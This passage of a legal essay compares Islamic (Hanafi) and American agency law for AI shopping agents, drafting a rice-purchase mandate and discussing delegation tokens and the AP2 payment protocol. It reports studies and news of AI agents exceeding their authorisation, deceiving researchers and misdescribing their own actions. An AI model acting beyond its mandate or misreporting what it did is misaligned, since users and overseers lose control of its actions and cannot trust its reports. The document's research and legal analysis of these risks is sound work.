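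Newer lawsuits concern the developers themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported a suit over attacks by OpenAI's AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed its own case on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. These claims concern the company's own conduct, so even a final judgment might not settle when an AI agent's order binds its user.

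According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing described uncertainty about when, and whether, an AI agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. The company also warned that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be enforceable or adequate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public in October, and *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that it also covers liability for AI agents.

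Companies list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from investors who might later say they weren't warned. Stern and Greenwood, by contrast, call it well settled in the United States that AI agents can form contracts for their users. Both can be right if the law is clear about ordinary orders but unclear about orders the user had ruled out.

### The two systems side by side

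| Point | Islamic law, mainly Hanafi | Common law, mainly American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of the agent | Sound mind and discernment; a discerning child qualifies | Legal personality and enough understanding for the task; a child may qualify |
| Unauthorised acts | A purchase normally belongs to the agent; a sale awaits ratification | Neither binds the principal without apparent authority, estoppel or ratification |
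| Who performs the contract | The agent if he contracts in his own name, otherwise the principal | The principal, and also the agent if he did not disclose him |
| Protection of third parties | Usually a claim against the agent | Apparent authority against the principal, or the agent's implied promise |
| Loyalty | Bans on particular kinds of self-dealing | A general duty of loyalty, which the principal can relax after full disclosure |
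| Liability for wrongs | The person who did the act | That person and, if he is an employee, his employer |

The systems differ most in whom a seller can collect from. A Hanafi seller collects from the agent he dealt with, whereas an American seller can often collect from the agent's principal. Replacing the nephew with software therefore harms the Hanafi scheme more, because it removes the person the seller relied on. It also harms the common-law scheme, since software cannot honor an implied promise of authority, but the seller may still have a claim against the principal.

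A human agent who exceeds his price limit can lose the same amount under Hanafi law and common law. Under Hanafi law, a nephew who pays 420 dinars in his own name for rice worth 410 must keep it, and loses 10 dinars on resale. At common law, if he buys in his uncle's name and the uncle is not bound, the seller keeps the rice, resells it for 410 and claims the missing 10 dinars from the nephew.

The two systems differ more on the principal's death. Under the Restatement, an agent keeps his actual authority until he has notice of the death, whereas a Hanafi agent loses it at once. If a human buying agent places a shop owner's usual order without knowing that the owner has died, the American rule protects both the agent and the seller.

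Liability for sub-agents is another important difference. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent is responsible to the principal for the conduct of any sub-agent he appoints. Saudi law usually holds him liable only for his choice of sub-agent and the instructions he gave. So if a provider is the shop owner's agent and passes part of the job to another company, the American rule protects the shop owner much better.

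The common law's general duty of loyalty covers arrangements that the Majalla's specific bans miss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. The same duty would cover a provider's commission on the shop owner's rice, for which the Majalla probably gives the owner no remedy.

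The common law also prevents an agent from keeping a saving. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 finds them for $9,000 and may not bill his principal $10,000. 'Urwa acted consistently with this rule when he brought back both the sheep and the dinar.

A duty of loyalty requires someone to owe it, and Seng and Tan doubt that a program can owe fiduciary duties in any meaningful sense. The instrument theory in American law has the same drawback for users as the tool theory in Islamic law, because a provider that only supplies a tool owes them no loyalty.

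The instrument theory, which treats an AI agent as its user's tool, has opposite effects in the two systems when the agent harms a stranger. If the shop owner's software deletes the baker's order book, the Majalla makes the shop owner liable as the direct actor even if he was careful. In an American court, the baker would usually have to prove that the shop owner was negligent. Employer's liability would be better for the baker, but it requires a wrong by an employee, and software can be neither an employee nor a wrongdoer.

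The baker could also sue the provider over the product. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains, he might argue that the design was defective because the AI agent lacked adequate safeguards or did not ask for human approval before a high-stakes action. A court would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. This claim does not require treating the AI agent as anyone's legal agent.

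### Rice at 420 dinars under apparent authority

To apply apparent authority to the 420-dinar purchase, a court first needs a person who could be the agent. Suppose it accepts that the provider qualifies. The provider had no actual authority to buy at 420 dinars, because the shop owner clearly set a limit of 400. Apparent authority depends on what the shop owner conveyed to the seller.

A seller who has never dealt with the shop has a weak case. He saw the owner's name and address only in an order the AI agent wrote. He could argue that the working bank card was a sign from the owner himself, since somebody must have connected it. This argument has some force, although the owner gave his card details to the provider, not the seller.

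The case is much stronger if the shop owner opened an account with the seller and paid for six earlier orders placed by the same AI agent. The seller could then reasonably believe that the seventh was authorised too. An extra 20 dinars would not have given him reason to doubt this, but an order for ten tonnes should have.

If there was apparent authority, the shop owner must take the rice and pay the seller 420 dinars, but he can claim against the provider for exceeding its authority. Riedl and Desai would require an agent who was permitted to spend $100 but spent $150 to repay the extra $50, so the provider would owe the shop owner 20 dinars. AAOIFI's rule would give him only the 10 dinars above the market price. If there was no apparent authority, the shop owner can refuse the rice, and the seller can claim his loss from the provider.

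An American court is more likely to treat the AI agent as an instrument, which would make this agency analysis unnecessary. The order would be the shop owner's own, and he would owe 420 dinars even to a seller he had never dealt with, unless the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake. Users are therefore worse off under the instrument theory than under agency law, which requires a new seller to show why he believed the AI agent had authority.

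On the most workable reading, Hanafi law treats the purchase as suspended until the shop owner accepts or rejects it. The six earlier orders would matter only as evidence that he had raised his limit.

### Islamic equivalents of apparent authority

Classical jurists had no general doctrine of apparent authority, but several of their rules protect people who rely on appearances. For example, custom normally lets a buyer rely on an agent's power to give the usual credit. But custom only fills gaps in the principal's order and does not override a clear limit, whereas the main purpose of apparent authority is to override private limits. The Maliki rule that a principal must accept a small excess does override the limit, but it applies regardless of what the seller believed.

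Hanafi jurists went further with slaves and children. Besides the rules against limiting a slave to one trade or withdrawing his permission in private, al-Marghinani held in the Hidaya that a master who sees his slave buying and selling and says nothing has permitted him to trade. People who see the slave trading assume he has permission and would suffer if he did not, so a master who objects ought to stop him. Article 971 of the Majalla applies the same rule to a guardian who watches a discerning child trade.

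Al-Shafi'i disagreed, as did Zufar, another of Abu Hanifa's pupils. They argued that silence is ambiguous, because a master may keep quiet out of anger as easily as approval. Hanafi jurists themselves did not extend the rule to free people. According to the sixteenth-century jurist Ibn Nujaym, an owner who silently watches a stranger sell his goods has not made the stranger his agent.

The Hanafi rule on notice of dismissal only partly protects outsiders, because it depends on whether the agent knows of the dismissal, not on whether the seller does. Suppose the uncle dismisses his nephew on Monday, and on Tuesday the nephew buys rice in his uncle's name from their usual seller. At common law, the purchase binds the uncle if the seller could still reasonably believe that the nephew had authority. In Hanafi law, it does not bind him, because the nephew knew he had been dismissed.

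Liability for deception (taghrir) is closer to estoppel. Under article 658 of the Majalla, a person who deceives another in a contract for value must compensate the other for the loss. In one of its examples, a man tells the tradesmen in a market that a child is his son and has his permission to trade. If the child turns out to be somebody else's, the tradesmen can recover from the man the value of what they sold the child. By analogy, a shop owner who told a seller that his AI agent could order without restriction, while secretly limiting it to 400 dinars, would have to compensate the seller for the loss the deception caused, but would not owe the price under a contract. Merely keeping the limit to himself would probably not count as deception.

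The rule about silence may be the more useful one for AI agents. Suppose the shop owner receives a report of every purchase, sees that his AI agent has exceeded its limit four times, and does nothing. Sellers have little or nothing to claim from an AI agent, as with the slave and the child, so al-Marghinani's concern for people who deal with them applies here too. A Hanafi jurist who accepts that comparison could hold that the owner has permitted the fifth purchase. But Zufar's objection would be strong if the reports went to a mailbox the owner never opened.

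## Writing a mandate for an AI agent

The shop owner's order for 100 kilograms of rice at no more than 400 dinars is valid, but it leaves the law to decide what happens if delivery takes the total above 400, if the seller has only 50 kilograms, or if a second AI agent places the order. A longer mandate could settle most of these points in advance.

Suppose the rice is for a wedding on Friday, 11 December 2026. The draft below mostly follows Hanafi rules but borrows from other schools and modern codes where their rules suit software better.

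| Subject | Clause | Rule behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | The AI agent buys in the shop owner's name and tells the seller that it is software. | Article 1461 of the Majalla gives the duties of the contract to a principal whom the agent names. Abu Yusuf let a seller cancel if he learned too late that the agent was a child. |
| Kind | Long-grain white rice, unbroken, for a wedding meal on 11 December. | The principal must name the kind (article 1468), and a stated purpose is part of the order (article 1481). |
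| Quantity | 100 kilograms in one order, and no less. | Article 1480 would otherwise bind him to a part of the rice. |
| Price | At most 400 dinars, including delivery, tax and fees. | A purchase above the limit does not bind him (article 1479), but the limit might not otherwise cover delivery. |
| Payment | By the shop's card. No credit and no interest. | Buying on credit breaks an order to pay cash (article 1479), and interest is unlawful. |
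| Time | The AI agent orders by 18:00 on 9 December, for delivery by noon on 10 December. Its authority then ends. | A date by itself may fix only the start of the authority (article 1456), but AAOIFI lets the parties agree on an end. |
| Deviation | The AI agent may pay less. It may not change anything else. | A lower price is no breach (article 1479), but a different kind never binds the principal (article 1470). |
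| Self-dealing | No purchase from the provider, its companies or a seller that pays it, unless the shop owner has approved that seller and the payment. | Article 1488 stops an agent from selling his own goods to his principal. Saudi article 491 also covers commissions. |
| Sub-agents | Other AI agents may collect prices but not order. They stop when the first one stops. | Article 1466 forbids delegation without permission, but lets an authorised sub-agent outlast the agent. |
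| Referral | The AI agent asks before it pays a seller the shop has never used, or if no offer meets these terms. Silence means no. | AAOIFI allows a mandate that requires consultation, and silence alone does not normally ratify a purchase. |
| Records | The provider keeps this mandate, the offers compared, all messages and the order for a year, and cannot edit them. | An agent owes his principal an account (Saudi article 497) and may not reassign a purchase afterwards (article 1486). |
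| Revocation | Authority ends when the revocation reaches the provider's system. The AI agent checks for one just before it orders. | The principal may dismiss his agent (article 1521), but article 1523 delays the effect until the agent knows. |

The clauses on self-dealing, records and revocation create duties for the provider, so the shop owner cannot impose them by typing them into a chat window. The provider has to accept them, and a provider that describes itself as the supplier of a tool probably has not done so. A form offered by the provider, with blanks for the goods, price and dates, would be better evidence of agreement. It would also spare the shop owner from writing twelve clauses to buy a few sacks of rice, since most of the clauses would stay the same from one order to the next.

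### How often AI agents exceed their instructions

A clear mandate helps only if the AI agent keeps to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents do so on 286 tasks in ten fields, including shopping and finance. They based the tasks on 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had exceeded its instructions. For each task, they specified what the user had asked for, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent was allowed to consult a programmers' forum about an error but not to post there from the user's account. The test software did not block the forbidden actions.

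Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort, in three programs that connect a model to its tools. The AI agent did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations, but was almost the same at both levels of reasoning effort. It was also about the same, at 19.1%, in runs that completed the task. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure, led to violations more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions from outsiders did (17.6%).

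The overall rate probably overstates the risk in a simple order for rice, because each task contained some pressure towards a known kind of failure. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance and limited runs to five minutes, so they could have missed other violations.

Explicit rules seem to greatly help AI models decide whether to act or ask the user first. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on this decision with written policies. When the policies were in ordinary language, the models' accuracy, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. Without such policies, ten models chose the same response as most human annotators in 51% to 73% of scenarios, though the annotators also disagreed with one another.

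*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats explicit limits as a problem for researchers testing whether AI agents can infer what a user would allow, because once the prompt states the limits, the agent only has to match its actions against the text. A shop owner, by contrast, wants the agent to check its actions against stated limits instead of inferring what is allowed.

The wording of a price limit also affects how well an AI agent keeps to it. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) gave 22 configurations of AI agents 291 shopping tasks with budgets and coupons. The agents kept to the budget in 87% of outputs when it was a range, 85% when it was a maximum, and only 49% when it was "around" a certain amount, often because they spent too little. The shop owner should therefore write "at most 400 dinars", but he should not rely on wording alone, since the agents still failed to keep to a maximum in 15%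 of outputs.

Newer models are not always better at staying within their authority. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned authorised scope and the other how the model reported its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

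An AI agent may misdescribe what it did, so its own summary is poor evidence of whether it kept to the mandate. The records clause should require a record from the systems that handled the order and the payment.

### Clauses that software can enforce

Ordinary software can enforce a clause that depends on a number, a date or a name on a list. The shop owner's bank can enforce the cap of 400 dinars and refuse any payment made after 18:00 on Wednesday or to a seller he has not listed.

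Other clauses need judgment, because no simple check can establish whether rice is good enough for a wedding, whether an unfamiliar seller looks honest, or what merchants in the district customarily include in a price. A spending cap would not stop the agent from buying 395 dinars' worth of wheat. Whether a seller pays the provider a commission is a matter of fact, but the provider may be the only party that knows, so an auditor or a court has to enforce that clause.

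The shop owner can replace some of this judgment with a list. If he names six products he would accept for the wedding, a program can check the order against them. But then the AI agent can't buy anything else, even a better and cheaper product, so it has less freedom than article 1474 gives a human agent.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish limits on the resources an AI agent may use, such as a folder or a database, from limits on the tasks it may do. Programs can enforce limits on resources reliably, but open-ended tasks are hard to reduce to rules. South and colleagues think plain language is convenient for users but too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They suggest having a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves. The user needs to check these rules carefully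 because, if the model translates "at most 400 dinars" as a limit on the price before delivery when he meant the total, the bank will enforce the wrong limit.

### Authenticated delegation

A limit that the shop owner gives only to his AI agent tells the seller nothing. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets a seller verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the AI agent acts for, and what that person has authorised. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logging in and for giving one online service limited access to another, as when a calendar reads a traveller's flight bookings. For the rice, it would work as follows:

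1. The shop owner logs in to an identity service, which can confirm to others who he is.
2. He registers the AI agent with that service. The AI agent's provider could do this for him automatically.
3. The AI agent gets an identity token, a digital record that identifies it and may describe its abilities and limitations.
4. The shop owner signs a delegation token, which links his identity to the AI agent's and sets out the scope of its authority and when it expires.
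5. The AI agent presents the delegation token to the rice seller.
6. The seller's system verifies both identities and the signature, and checks that the order is within the scope.

The delegation token can also include an address where sellers can check whether the user has revoked it. In the earlier case of an order placed one minute after revocation, a seller that checked this address would have refused the order, so nobody would need to ask whether notice of the revocation had reached the AI agent.

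A token that includes the price limit would also weaken the seller's best argument in the dispute over rice at 420 dinars, which was that he could not have known about the limit. If his system has received a token with a limit of 400, he can hardly claim he reasonably believed that the AI agent was allowed to pay 420. The shop owner would also have a much better case under article 8 of the United Nations Model Law. The limit applies under Hanafi law with or without the token, but the token would make it easier to prove.

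A seller who can see that the buyer will pay 400 dinars has little reason to offer the rice for 380, so the shop owner would do better to show the limit only to whoever handles the payment.

### Signed mandates in payment protocols

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) takes this approach. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, is now developing it. A "mandate" in AP2 is a signed digital record that covers less than an agent's legal mandate.

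*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version of AP2, has two kinds of record, both called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the AI agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A user who is present approves the final order himself. If he will be away, he signs "open" mandates, which contain only limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order.

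Suppose the shop owner wants the AI agent to buy the rice while he is away. The AI agent drafts the limits, and he approves them on a screen that ordinary code controls, perhaps with a fingerprint. When the AI agent finds the rice, the seller signs the details of the order and the AI agent signs the closed mandates. The seller checks the goods against the shop owner's limits, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. If both checks succeed, the order goes ahead and the AI agent receives signed receipts.

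AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers much of the draft mandate, but not all of it:

| Clause | What AP2 provides |
| --- | --- |
| Kind | A list of acceptable products, each with its own code |
| Quantity | An exact number of items |
| Price | A maximum payment and, if the user wishes, a minimum |
| Payment | A list of permitted cards or accounts |
| Time | Earliest and latest payment dates, and an expiry time |
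| Self-dealing | A list of permitted sellers, but no check for commissions |
| Sub-agents | Nothing yet, because the specification leaves delegation between AI agents for later |
| Referral | A seller can require the user to return and confirm |
| Records | Signed mandates and receipts, but no rule on how long to keep them |
| Revocation | Advice to keep mandates short and let users manage those still in force |

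AP2 is stricter than the Majalla about quantity. If the shop owner authorises four 25-kilogram sacks and the AI agent tries to buy two, the check fails, whereas article 1480 would make him accept the two sacks. If a system does not recognise a limit, AP2 also treats the order as having failed to meet it, so the shop owner could not add "fit for a wedding" and rely on the seller's software to interpret it.

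This strictness suits software because a human agent who overspends keeps the goods himself, whereas software can't. Under AP2, an order for 420 dinars fails before the rice changes owner or anyone owes payment for it.

AP2 supplies evidence of what the user approved, but leaves payment networks and courts to decide who is liable if something still goes wrong. Because the price limit is in the payment mandate, the seller's payment processor may see it when the seller does not. A court might then have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the seller's.

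### What Islamic finance asks for

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal governance framework specific to AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. Its search terms were in English, so it may have missed guidance from Islamic finance bodies. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 resolution and the Islamic studies discussed earlier deal mostly with AI in general, but several of their requirements apply directly to a mandate.

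The first demand is human responsibility. Most of the scholars at Doha kept responsibility with people, and Harman and colleagues want the institution that deploys an AI system to accept all of it. The draft mandate does not meet this demand, because it limits the AI agent but does not specify who pays if the agent breaks a limit. An added clause could make the shop owner answerable to the seller for orders within the mandate, and require the provider to compensate the owner when its software breaks a limit through the provider's fault. This clause does not conflict with the ban on guarantees in an agency contract, because the provider would pay only for its own fault.

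Harman and colleagues also want qualified scholars to audit AI systems in Islamic finance periodically. When an AI agent buys rice, the goods are plainly lawful, and the main risk is probably that it accepts an instalment plan with interest at checkout. A scholar could approve the standard mandate once, including its ban on interest, and then review a sample of completed purchases rather than every order. An agent that invests money would need closer review, because whether an investment is lawful can change with the company's business.

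The Academy asks for honest, documented and transparent use of AI. The clauses on name and records meet much of this. Harman and colleagues also want the algorithms to be open to inspection, but the shop owner would learn little from inspecting a large AI model about why it preferred one seller. A record of the offers it compared, with any commissions, would be more useful to him and to a judge.

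### When the AI agent should ask first

If the shop owner has to approve every search, message and payment to meet the demand for human responsibility, the agent saves him little or no work in buying the rice. Pochampally writes that asking about everything "defeats the purpose of having an agent." Jurists allowed agency because people cannot do everything themselves.

Frequent requests can also make approval meaningless. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without reading the requests. This could leave the shop owner worse off legally. If the AI agent pays 430 dinars on its own, he can argue that it exceeded his limit, but if he has tapped "approve" on a screen that showed that price, he has consented to it.

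Some evidence supports asking. Zhang and colleagues found violations in 14.0% of the runs in which the AI agent consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which it did not. They caution that this is only an association. Another AI model also played the user. It had clear requirements and replied whenever the agent asked, unlike a shop owner with a queue of customers.

AI agents are not very reliable at deciding when to ask. In Pochampally's study, all ten models asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a model's cautious answers about hypothetical purchases are poor evidence of how it will behave with a real card.

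The mandate should therefore list the events that require the agent to ask the shop owner first, and ordinary software should make the agent wait for his answer where it can. For example, the bank could hold any first payment to a new seller until the shop owner confirms it. Al-Marghinani makes an exception for a sub-agent who buys at a price the agent has already fixed, which supports this selective approach. If the shop owner has already settled the price, the product and a list of sellers, he has little left to approve.

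The form of the question also matters. When Pochampally answered AI agents' questions with a fixed "yes", the agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. A good question to ask the shop owner would be whether to pay a named new seller 390 dinars, including delivery, for 100 kilograms by Thursday noon.

He might still miss the message. Under the draft, silence means no, so the AI agent's authority would lapse on Wednesday evening and there would be no rice for the wedding. To avoid this, he could name one trusted seller from whom the agent may buy within the same limits if he has not replied by 17:00.
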